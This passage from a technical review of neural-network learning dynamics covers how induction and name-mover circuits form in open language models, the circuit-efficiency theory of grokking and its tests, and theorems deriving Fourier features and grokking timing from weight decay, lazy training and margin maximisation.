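To find out whether the method had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the name task's circuit at the end of training. It has three steps. First, induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which find earlier copies of a token) detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads then pass on information about that name, which steers the name movers away from it. Finally, the name movers copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one. The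 team then altered the signals along each of these routes at earlier checkpoints and measured the effect. Once the circuit had formed, each step's share of the effect stayed stable, generally above 50% and above 70% for the final step.

The kinds of head and the connections between them remained stable, even though the particular heads changed. But larger models' circuits tended to contain more components, and they included duplicate-token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked. On a pronoun task, the set of components changed considerably even late in training.

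In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks what two models must share before we can say they have the same circuit. The same question applies to two checkpoints of one model. The 160-million-parameter model had several circuits in succession if we define a circuit by its heads, but only one if we define it by the steps of its computation. An explanation of how training produces this circuit would therefore have to account for the steps, since the heads can change without affecting the result.

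### Later studies of open models

In the preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at ten checkpoints each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. Xu tracked induction heads alongside attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

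The two kinds of head formed at very different times. In OLMo, Xu dates the induction circuit to 23 billion tokens, but only 7% of heads were sinks at 117 billion tokens. At the next checkpoint, 264 billion, 70% were. The share rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In all three models, the first two layers had no sinks at any checkpoint. Xu attributes this to the architecture because it held for different training data, but did not test this by changing the architecture.

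The induction circuit's membership also changed. About two-thirds of the final induction heads already qualified within the first 2% of training. But many other early induction heads later lost the role, so of all the heads in either the early or the final set, only about a third were in both. When Xu deleted groups of heads, the former induction heads that had become sinks no longer mattered to induction, but those that had become duplicate-token heads still did, because finding an earlier copy of the current token is one step towards induction. Testing only for the induction attention pattern therefore misses part of the circuit.

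The dates are less certain. OLMoE already had its induction circuit at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so that figure is only an upper limit. OLMo's date of 23 billion tokens looks very late compared with Pythia's 2 billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, left out the OLMo models because they thought the phase change had probably happened before the first checkpoint, which they put at 4 billion tokens. Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. Xu counts a head once its attention to the right token passes a fixed multiple of its attention elsewhere, while Aoyama and colleagues look for when the prefix-matching score starts to rise.

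### Separating the parts of the recipe

Large training runs are expensive, so researchers seldom repeat one with a single setting changed. Checkpoints from a single run can show when a circuit forms, but not which training choice determined the timing. The Pythia models share their architecture, data and batch size (the amount of text in each training step). Any of these could explain why induction heads form at 2 billion tokens across the models, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that the shared data may be the reason.

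Comparing different families of models doesn't isolate the effect of a single training choice. Xu attributes the difference between Pythia and OLMo to their training data, because both are dense models (not mixtures of experts) of about the same size. But OLMo also has a different architecture, with twice as many attention heads per layer, and was trained on ten times as many tokens. The data, the architecture, or the number of tokens could have made OLMo's attention sinks appear suddenly.

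*Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference abstract, describes a rare controlled comparison at a larger scale, between versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed, data order or choice of data. The versions gave different output probabilities, but these became more similar during training. The abstract reports only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the circuits also became more similar.

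Small models make controlled comparisons affordable. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (in sequences) and the context length C (in tokens per sequence) one at a time. They also trained some larger models and included public Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then fitted a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads start to form:

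steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each step processes B × C tokens, so the model sees about e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens before induction heads form. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Model size had no significant effect. The predictions correlated closely with the observed formation times (r = 0.986), and six settings repeated with three seeds gave consistent results.

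Part of the apparent agreement on a few billion tokens may therefore come from the large batches that large models use. Longer contexts also make induction heads form in fewer steps but after more tokens, so whether they speed up or slow down formation depends on which unit is used. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which derives formation times mathematically, reports that longer contexts slow it down.

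Context length also affects whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues saw none with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. They suspect that short stretches of ordinary text contain too few repeated word pairs. In another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reports that models trained on artificial data easily learned induction from contexts of only four tokens. This suggests that the minimum context length depends more on the data than on the architecture.

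The formula doesn't fit every training setup. The small models of Olsson and colleagues processed about a million tokens per step in contexts of 8,192 tokens, or about 128 sequences. Here the formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about 370 million tokens, but the phase change came at 1 to 3 billion. The contexts were four times as long as the longest that Aoyama and colleagues trained with, so the formula may not extend that far. It also leaves out the learning rate, which was still rising at 370 million tokens in the Olsson runs.

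## The circuit-efficiency argument and its tests

Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay removes the memorised answers because the Fourier circuit needs smaller weights, but they could not test this. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues developed the idea into a theory and used it to predict the results of new experiments.

### Why an efficient circuit gains

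Even after a network answers every training sum correctly, larger logits still lower the loss. With 113 possible answers, the loss is 0.56 when the correct answer's logit is 5 higher than each of the others, and 0.005 when it is 10 higher. But larger logits generally need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles where the two effects balance.

Suppose the network contains two circuits that both fit the training data. A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm. Strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other keeps the logits as large with a smaller norm, so training continues to shift towards the more efficient circuit long after training accuracy reaches 100%. If that circuit is also the one that generalises, test accuracy eventually rises.

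On this account, grokking needs three ingredients:

1. The network can form a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that both fit the training data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit develops more slowly, so the network memorises first.

Varma and colleagues built a small simulation in which a fixed lookup table stands in for each circuit. Both tables give the right answers on the training data. On test data, the generalising table gives right answers and the memorising table gives wrong answers with high confidence. Training can change only each table's strength, which is the product of two adjustable factors. The gradient on each factor is proportional to the other factor, so a small starting value makes a circuit slow to grow. One factor starts at 0 for both circuits. In the main run, the other starts at 0.005 for the generalising circuit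 and 1 for the memorising circuit, so the generalising circuit's initial gradient is 200 times smaller.

| Setting | Norm needed (generalising, memorising) | Starting factor (generalising, memorising) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss falls late |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Both circuits equally fast | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | Test loss falls with training loss |

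In the first setting, the generalising circuit didn't grow noticeably until about step 2,500. It then replaced the memorising circuit, while the total norm fell. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking in a simple system. It isn't evidence about why real generalising circuits are slow, because the researchers built the slowness into it.

### How two circuits share the output

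The same model gives the final balance between the circuits. Let w_G and w_M be the logits that the generalising and memorising circuits contribute to the right answer on training data, and let P_G and P_M be the weight norm each needs to produce a logit of 1. The model also needs a rule for how norm grows with output. In a simple network with κ layers of weights, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore assume that a circuit needs a norm of w^(1/κ) × P to produce a logit of w. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared norms:

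penalty = (λ/2) × (w_G^(2/κ) × P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) × P_M²)

The training loss depends only on the total, w_G + w_M, because both circuits give the same answers on the training data. We can therefore fix the total at 1 and find the split with the lowest penalty. Suppose the memorising circuit needs twice the norm, so P_G = 1 and P_M = 2.

With κ = 1, the penalty is proportional to w_G² + 4w_M². This expression equals 4 if the memorising circuit produces all the output and 1 if the generalising circuit does. Its minimum is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, reached when the generalising circuit produces 80% of the output and the memorising circuit 20%. At that split, a little extra output from either circuit raises the penalty at the same rate (2 × 0.8 = 8 × 0.2). With κ = 2, the penalty is proportional to w_G + 4w_M, so moving output to the generalising circuit always lowers it, and that circuit ends up producing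 all the output.

Both results agree with the theorem that Varma and colleagues prove for any number of circuits. When κ is below 2, each circuit's share is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). When κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit survives. For the example above, this gives:

| κ | Exponent of P | Generalising share | Memorising share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.2 (used in the simulation) | −3 | 89% | 11% |
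| 1.5 | −6 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 or more | none | 100% | 0% |

So a network can generalise well and still contain some memorisation. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma pointed out that, for small κ, the theory predicts a small gap between training and test loss even with plenty of data. He said such a gap does exist and suggested using measured efficiencies to predict its size, which the paper doesn't do.

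The model treats weight decay as an L2 penalty, but the experiments used AdamW, whose weight decay is not equivalent to an L2 penalty. The equations therefore describe the real networks only approximately.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues use the amount of training data to explain the second ingredient, the generalising circuit's higher efficiency. If a network trained on D sums plus one more were more efficient than a network trained on the D sums alone, it would also have been a better solution for those D sums, and training on them should already have produced it. So, on average, extra data should leave efficiency unchanged or reduce it.

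A generalising circuit already gets the new sum right and doesn't need to change, but a memorising circuit usually gets it wrong and needs more weight to store it. P_M should therefore rise with D while P_G stays the same. Varma and colleagues assume that memorising is more efficient for a handful of examples. If so, the two circuits are equally efficient at some intermediate size, which they call the critical dataset size, D_crit. Training should end with mostly the generalising circuit well above D_crit and mostly the memorising one well below it. For some tasks, the full set of possible inputs may be too small to reach D_crit.

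The weight decay strength λ multiplies both circuits' penalties equally, so it does not change which circuit is more efficient. It does affect the size of the total logit and how long training takes. The theory therefore predicts that D_crit is the same for every λ above zero. This prediction is risky because one might easily expect stronger decay to allow generalisation from less data.

### Measuring efficiency

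The first test measures how each circuit's efficiency depends on D, which requires networks that contain only one circuit. To get pure memorisation, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition (P = 113) with random answers, so there was no rule to learn. For pure generalisation, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logits' norm came from the waves that a Fourier circuit produces. They varied the random seed, λ and D, and recorded each network's weight norm and its logit for the right answer.

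They then grouped the runs into six bands of similar logits. Within a band, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when D was larger, while the norm of the generalising networks didn't depend on D. Both results match the prediction.

But efficiency varied widely between networks with different seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that different sets of key frequencies have different efficiencies. Random answers may also make memorisation look less efficient than it is. A network that memorises real sums can store one answer for both a + b and b + a, but random answers remove that shortcut. This wouldn't change the direction of the trend, but it could shift the point where the two curves cross.

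### Ungrokking

If D_crit exists, a network that has learned the general method should lose it when the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a subset and measured accuracy on the remaining sums.

The networks kept their high test accuracy with large subsets, but with small ones it fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Plotted against subset size, test accuracy changed sharply, and the curves for different values of λ almost coincided. In one set of runs, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 sums, an intermediate size led to middling accuracy. The researchers also tried nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutations. Many showed clear ungrokking, and in most the threshold didn't depend on λ.

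Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory, because several rival explanations of grokking don't predict it. If a network generalises once it finds a good representation of the numbers, or once it reaches the general circuit by a random walk, removing some training examples should not make it return to memorising. Ungrokking is also more specific than catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new material. In ungrokking, the network trains on nothing new, and every remaining example is consistent with the general method.

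The theory predicts that there should be a threshold and that λ shouldn't move it, but it doesn't predict where the threshold is, as Varma confirmed on AXRP. He also agreed that ungrokking should take longer with weaker weight decay and said he was fairly sure he remembered seeing this, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Semi-grokking

Near D_crit, a network should end with one circuit or the other if κ is 2 or more, and with a mixture if κ is below 2. With a mixture, test accuracy should rise late but stop well short of 100%, a pattern Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory doesn't fix κ, so it allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it.

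Semi-grokking is hard to produce because grokking takes far longer with less data, the random seed changes both circuits' efficiencies, and accuracy is very sensitive to the balance between the two circuits. In the simple model, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as the generalising circuit's logit exceeds the memorising one's. Real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the circuits are stronger on some inputs than on others.

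Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of D_crit so that random variation might balance the circuits in a few runs. At least six networks showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, one of which reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. One network, trained on 1,532 sums, reached about 55% accuracy at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Its accuracy then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped.

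The researchers suspect that a more efficient generalising circuit took over at that point. They also guess that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, the middling accuracies are temporary stages in the shift to a better circuit rather than stable mixtures. Six runs on one task show that semi-grokking happens, but they support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

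The two kinds of experiment also give different thresholds. Networks ungrokked to about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training sums, while a network that started from random weights reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the training path affect which circuits a network finds. In a related experiment, networks that started from a generalising solution reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The efficiency argument describes the best balance of circuits, and training from random weights may not reach it.

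### Slow formation and shared weights

The theory doesn't explain the third ingredient, the slow growth of the generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues borrow Jermyn and Shlegeris's suggestion that a generalising circuit has several parts that are useful only together. Each part gets little gradient until the others have grown, so the circuit grows slowly at first and then quickly. A memorising circuit, by contrast, can store its answers one at a time. On AXRP, Varma added that the generalising circuit also needs some gradient at the start, perhaps because a random network already contains weak versions of it. This would fit the Fourier circuit, whose key frequencies are typically the ones that were strongest at initialisation. But neither suggestion predicts how long the delay should be.

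The model also gives each circuit its own weights, so the circuits interact only through their logits. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" in the interview. He said that the same weights account for much of the norm before and after a network generalises, and that a circuit probably changes form as it grows rather than only scaling up.

The task may affect how separate the circuits are. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill et al. (2023) studied sparse parity, where the network has to predict whether the number of 1s among a few relevant bits is odd or even. They found two largely distinct subnetworks, which is closer to the two-circuit model. A small group of neurons grew rapidly in norm and came to determine the network's predictions, while the other neurons slowly shrank in norm.

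Even in modular addition, a falling norm doesn't always mean that one circuit is replacing another. In one grokking run that Varma and colleagues examined, the norm peaked by step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the logits from both circuits rose while the norm fell. Test loss began to improve only at about step 3,500. The researchers suggest that training was first removing weights that neither circuit needed. They caution that their method of separating the logits tends to attribute some memorised output to the Fourier circuit.

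### Data thresholds and training time

Later papers often report a critical amount of data, but this is usually the smallest dataset on which a network generalises before training stops, which can be much larger than D_crit. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation within 40,000 epochs when training on 20% of the sums (about 2,550), but the network trained on 1,532 sums did generalise after 18 million epochs.

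The difference matters for *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025), which reports generalisation below the critical threshold. The researchers trained a teacher network on arithmetic modulo 113, then trained a student on arithmetic modulo 107 with the teacher's output probabilities as an additional target. With 20% of the table, or about 2,290 examples, the student generalised quickly. Without the teacher, it had still not generalised after 30,000 steps. This shows that a teacher can greatly speed up generalisation, but not that the student was below D_crit. The teacher's probabilities also change what the student has to fit, so the threshold for training on answers alone may not apply. Students also generalised without weight decay and while their weight norm rose, which is harder for the theory to explain.

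Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often a transformer with 11,856 parameters generalised, usually with ten seeds per setting. The network was trained on tasks such as ab + cd modulo 10, where each input is a single digit. It generalised in four of ten runs when trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, and in all ten when trained on 3,000. For the same formula modulo 8, 2,000 examples were enough in all ten runs. The sharp threshold fits the efficiency account, but the theory doesn't predict its dependence on the number of possible answers. The runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so the threshold again partly reflects training time.

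Ootani also found that changing the number of processor threads, which affects only rounding, switched the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs, though the overall success rate didn't detectably change. Near a threshold, results from only a few seeds can therefore be misleading.

### Weight decay in later studies

The prediction that λ doesn't affect D_crit applies to the end point of training, so some values of λ may still fail to produce grokking in practice. In Ootani's network, the success rate rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero when decay became stronger still. The two-circuit model allows for both effects. The change from one circuit to the other may take longer than the training run if decay is very weak, and when decay is very strong, the solution with the lowest total loss, including the weight penalty, may have no working circuit.

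*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers this range more densely, with 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23. All used the same 368 training sums but different combinations of learning rate and weight decay. One run reached 94.8% training accuracy and then fell to 20.4%, losing answers it had memorised. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that weight decay must pass a threshold before any Fourier structure forms. If that holds generally, the strength of weight decay, λ, matters more than Varma and colleagues assumed, since they required only that some decay be present.

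Measurements of the weight norm mostly agree with the theory when training includes weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports 14 runs with a clear delay between memorising and generalising. In all of them, the norm was smaller when the network generalised than when it had memorised, with a median ratio of 0.42. Runs whose norm fell faster also generalised sooner.

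Without weight decay, the norm can rise instead, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete here and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias towards the generalising circuit. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports another case outside the theory, in which networks trained without decay lost their ability to generalise after about 10 million steps, even though their training data hadn't changed.

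Other theories also assume two solutions but differ on what determines which one the network learns. According to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), both solutions can be stable when the amount of data is near the threshold. A small learning rate then tends to keep the network near the generalising solution, while a large one tends to lead to memorisation. This could help explain why the threshold depends on the starting point. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, rank the solutions by how tightly the loss constrains the nearby weights, instead of by norm, and attribute the timing to training dynamics. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also treats timing separately, accepting efficiency as an explanation of which circuit wins but offering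 another theory of how long the change takes.

### Networks with many circuits

The definition of efficiency assumes that a circuit can fit the training data by itself. That holds for modular addition but not for language, where a model needs spelling, grammar, facts and much else to predict the next token. An induction head fits only some of the data, and a previous-token head produces no useful answer unless a later head reads its output, so we can't compare their efficiencies as the theory requires. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is less well defined in such models. They also expect many circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency, which would blur the sharp transition seen in modular addition.

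*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) looked for a critical dataset size in text tasks, including sentiment classification of Yelp reviews with a one-layer transformer. The researchers had to search for combinations of weight decay and initial weight scale that would produce grokking. They warn that changing the decay or removing data may have little effect on large language models.

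*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) offers a rival account for in-context learning. It proposes that the memorising and generalising circuits slow each other by reducing the loss that remains, so the outcome depends on how fast each one learns rather than on which needs a smaller weight norm. In the small model the paper studies, this accounts for the later disappearance of in-context learning, and for networks with the same settings ending up with different solutions when the variety of training tasks is near a threshold.

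## Theorems that derive a circuit or its timing

The circuit-efficiency argument predicts which circuit a network ends up using, but it gives no formula for how long the change takes. It also starts from circuits that researchers had already found instead of deriving them from the training recipe. Several groups have proved theorems that derive either a circuit or its timing, for networks simple enough to analyse completely.

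### Slow drift under weak weight decay

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that weak weight decay splits training into a fast stage and a slow one. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move continuously. A time t in gradient flow corresponds to about t/η ordinary steps. The weights w move according to:

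rate of change of w = −(gradient of the loss) − λw

In the limit of a small weight decay coefficient λ, the weights first follow the path they would take without decay, until they are close to a minimum of the loss. A large network usually has a continuous surface of minima, because many weight settings fit the data equally well. At times of order 1/λ, the weights drift along this surface in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. Training loss hardly changes during the drift, but test loss can change a lot.

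Both stages already appear in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty on the weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and target 1. The loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², so the data constrain w₁ but not w₂. Let the weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, with λ = 0.001. The gradient brings w₁ within 1% of its final value by about t = 5. Only decay acts on w₂, which shrinks as 2e^(−0.001t) and loses 99% of its size by about t = 4,600. If the true rule ignores x₂, the model's error on a test example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 is about w₂ once w₁ has settled. The test error therefore takes about a thousand times as long to disappear as the training error.

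Boursier and colleagues describe the general case. Without weight decay, linear regression ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights. With weight decay, the weights then drift to the perfect fit with the smallest norm. A model that starts with all weights at zero goes straight to the smallest-norm fit, so it has no delay. In the two-weight example, the test error falls smoothly, and the drop looks sudden only on a logarithmic time axis, which many plots of grokking use.

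The proof labels each weight setting with the minimum that training without weight decay would reach from there. Moving along the loss gradient does not change the label, because all points on one path without decay lead to the same minimum. Only weight decay changes the label, at a rate proportional to λ. The gradient keeps the weights close to the surface of minima, so the slow change in the label also describes how the weights move.

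The drift can end at any point where no small movement along the surface reduces the norm, even if a solution with a smaller norm exists elsewhere. The efficiency argument compares the norms of finished circuits, but weak decay can replace one circuit with a smaller-norm one in this way only if the surface of minima contains a path between them along which the norm decreases.

In one experiment, a model had to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half of its entries. The true table was a sum of three simple patterns (each a column multiplied by a row), but the model could use up to ten. With λ = 0.001, the training loss was almost zero by about t = 1, but the model was still using more patterns than it needed. From about t = 100, the drift changed the structure of the solution as well as its size, as all but three of the patterns began to fade. By t = 10,000, the model had recovered the true table.

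The theorem doesn't guarantee that a smaller norm improves test loss, since that depends on the task. It also assumes that the weights stay bounded without decay. This excludes networks that fit all their training data under cross-entropy, such as the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, because their weights would keep growing. The proof requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. However, Boursier and colleagues saw the same two stages when they trained a small ReLU network.

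### Large initial weights and lazy training

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, had already proved a timing result that covers classification. In their networks, as in the efficiency model, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power, c^L. They multiply the initial weights by a large factor α, arrange for the initial output to be zero, and let λ shrink as α grows. The network then changes from one kind of solution to another at about:

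t = (1/λ) × ln α

Until then, the weights keep nearly the same direction while their size shrinks as αe^(−λt). When the weights are large, a small change in their direction changes the output a lot, so the network can fit its training data with almost no change in direction. With L = 2 and α = 100, a given change in direction initially has 10,000 times the effect it would have at α = 1. This amplification disappears when αe^(−λt) falls to 1, at t = (1/λ) ln 100, or about 4.6/λ. After that, the weights have to change direction substantially for the network to keep fitting the data.

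Researchers call the early stage lazy training, or the kernel regime. A lazy network behaves like a linear model whose features (the quantities it combines into an answer) come from its random initialisation. In the later stage, called rich training, the network learns new features. Lyu and colleagues prove that the lazy network classifies like the linear model with the largest margin on the initial features. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score, on the example where this gap is smallest. After the transition, the network reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin at a given weight norm. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the margin to be the largest. As α grows, the transition becomes vanishingly short relative to the wait before it, so it looks sharp.

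The later solution can generalise better or worse than the early one, depending on the task. In one experiment, the right label depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs, and the network was trained on 256 examples. Ignoring constant factors, the early solution would need around 300,000 examples to generalise, while the late one, which favours using few inputs, would need around 100. As expected, test accuracy rose to 100% late in training. Lyu and colleagues then built a task that suited the early solution, and test accuracy started at 100% but later fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. Reducing the norm therefore helps only when the task has a low-norm solution that generalises.

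They also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, so a time of 1/λ corresponds to 5 million steps. The network fitted its training data within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped to 100% within about 10 million. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump, as the formula predicts. However, this network used ReLU and had 97 possible answers, while the classification theorem assumes smooth functions and two classes. The results therefore support the general mechanism but don't directly test the theorem.

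Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking depends on a lazy start, which can come from large initial weights or from multiplying the network's output by a large constant. When they repeated the one-layer transformer experiment of Nanda and colleagues, they could lengthen or remove the delay by changing only that constant. They also found grokking on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The weight norm rose during that training, so a falling norm can't be the general cause of grokking.

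Kumar and colleagues analyse a network learning the square of one particular combination of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples for this, but a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. With an amount of data between these two, a network that starts lazy can fit its training examples early and generalise later, once it has learned better features. The researchers also measure how well the initial features suit a task and find that a poor match lengthens the delay between fitting and generalising. They acknowledge having no exact theory of the training time or the amount of data required.

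Their result seems to conflict with a statement by Boursier and colleagues that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The network that learns the square is doing regression, and it is trained without decay. The two groups may mean different things by grokking. Without decay, the weights can move only while the training loss still has a gradient, so in the example of Kumar and colleagues the loss must be low but still falling when the features change. Boursier and colleagues consider a network that has already stopped at a minimum after training without decay.

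*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to poor initialisation. On this view, making the initial weights smaller relative to the target outputs can avoid the delay in generalisation. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), which reviews the experiments, describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation as still unclear. Experiments that hold the norm fixed during training address this question more directly.

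### Fourier features from the largest margin

The timing theorems describe the final solution only as one with a small norm or a large margin. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for modular addition, a solution with the largest margin is a Fourier circuit. This is the most direct derivation so far of a circuit from a training objective.

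Their network has one hidden layer and squares each neuron's input. Each neuron has a weight u_a for every possible first number a, a weight v_b for every second number b, and a weight w_c for every answer c. The logit for c is a sum over neurons:

logit for c = sum of (u_a + v_b)² × w_c

The theorem requires the modulus P to be an odd prime, the training data to include all P² sums, and the network to have at least 4(P − 1) neurons, or 448 for P = 113. In any network with the largest margin for its norm, every active neuron then uses a single frequency k, with weights of the form:

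u_a = r cos(2πka/P + θ_u), v_b = r cos(2πkb/P + θ_v), w_c = r cos(2πkc/P + θ_w)

The size r is the same in all three, and the offsets satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. The network uses each of the (P − 1)/2 possible frequencies at least once.

These weights carry out the rotation method. Expanding the square (u_a + v_b)² gives the term 2u_a v_b, which contains the product of a's wave and b's wave that the method needs. It also gives unwanted terms, which a group of neurons with the same frequency but different offsets can cancel. The network that Morwani and colleagues construct has 4(P − 1) neurons, or eight per frequency.

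The derivation has four steps:

1. An earlier theorem connects the objective to the margin. When the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the network that minimises cross-entropy plus the penalty has the largest possible margin for its norm.
2. The margin depends on the worst sum and the highest wrong answer, which makes it hard to maximise directly. Morwani and colleagues first maximise a simpler quantity, the average gap between the right answer and all the wrong ones, over all sums.
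3. The average gap is a total of separate contributions from each neuron, so they can find the best neuron on its own. It turns out to use a single frequency.
4. They combine such neurons into a network with the same gap for every sum and every wrong answer. The average gap then equals the smallest gap. Since no network can have a smallest gap above its average, this network also has the largest margin.

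The Fourier features come from step 3. Each of a neuron's three sets of weights, u, v and w, is a mixture of frequencies. Up to a constant and with suitable offsets, the neuron's contribution to the average gap is found by multiplying each frequency's strengths in u, v and w, then summing these products over all frequencies. The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron has a strength of 1 at a single frequency in all three sets, the product is 1. If the same norm is divided equally between two frequencies, each strength is 1/√2 and the two products add up to 0.71. Dividing it equally among all 56 frequencies for P = 113 gives 0.13. Concentrating each neuron on one frequency therefore produces the largest gap for a given norm.

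Step 4 explains why the network as a whole uses every frequency. The earlier example with P = 7 left out only frequency 3. Adding it raises the right answer's score from 2 to 3 and changes the wrong answers' scores, which had been uneven, to exactly −0.50 each.

Morwani and colleagues checked the theorem by training networks on addition modulo 71. With squared activations and the penalty that the theorem assumes, the network approached the predicted margin, almost every neuron used a single frequency, and all the frequencies appeared. A ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty came close, with neurons that typically had about 90% of their power in one frequency. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network of the same type that adds correctly without using single frequencies, but it has a smaller margin. The preference for a large margin therefore partly explains why the trained networks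 use single frequencies.

The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained mostly used three to five of the 56 frequencies, not all of them as the theorem predicts. One possible reason is the theorem's norm, which cubes the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of this length, so one large neuron has the same norm as several small ones with the same total output. Ordinary weight decay adds squares instead, so it penalizes the single large neuron less and might favour using fewer frequencies. The transformers also had a different architecture and trained on only 30% of the sums, so the norm may not be the main reason.

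The training data include every possible sum, so there is no test set and the theorem can't explain grokking. The proof also depends on all sums being interchangeable, which is no longer true when a random subset is missing. The theorem describes the best possible network but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it or how long that would take.

The same method works for some other tasks. For sparse parity, the network with the largest margin ignores the irrelevant bits and gives all the relevant ones weights of equal size. For combining rearrangements of up to five objects, each neuron uses one irreducible representation, which is a basic way of turning rearrangements into matrices so that multiplying the matrices combines the rearrangements. Rotations play this role in modular addition. For some other groups, the best network uses only some of the representations, so a theorem of this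 kind can also predict that some possible features will be absent.

### The order in which an induction head forms

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the parts of the induction-head circuit and the order in which they appear. The network is given a list of N pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again, and it has to give that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors in every list, so memorising them doesn't help.

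The network has two attention layers with one head each and a final linear layer. Each head writes its result to its own entries in the vector, so results never overlap as they can in an ordinary residual stream. All weights start at zero, and each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible lists. If vectors have D entries, the network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. Throughout training, 19 numbers provably describe all of these weights.

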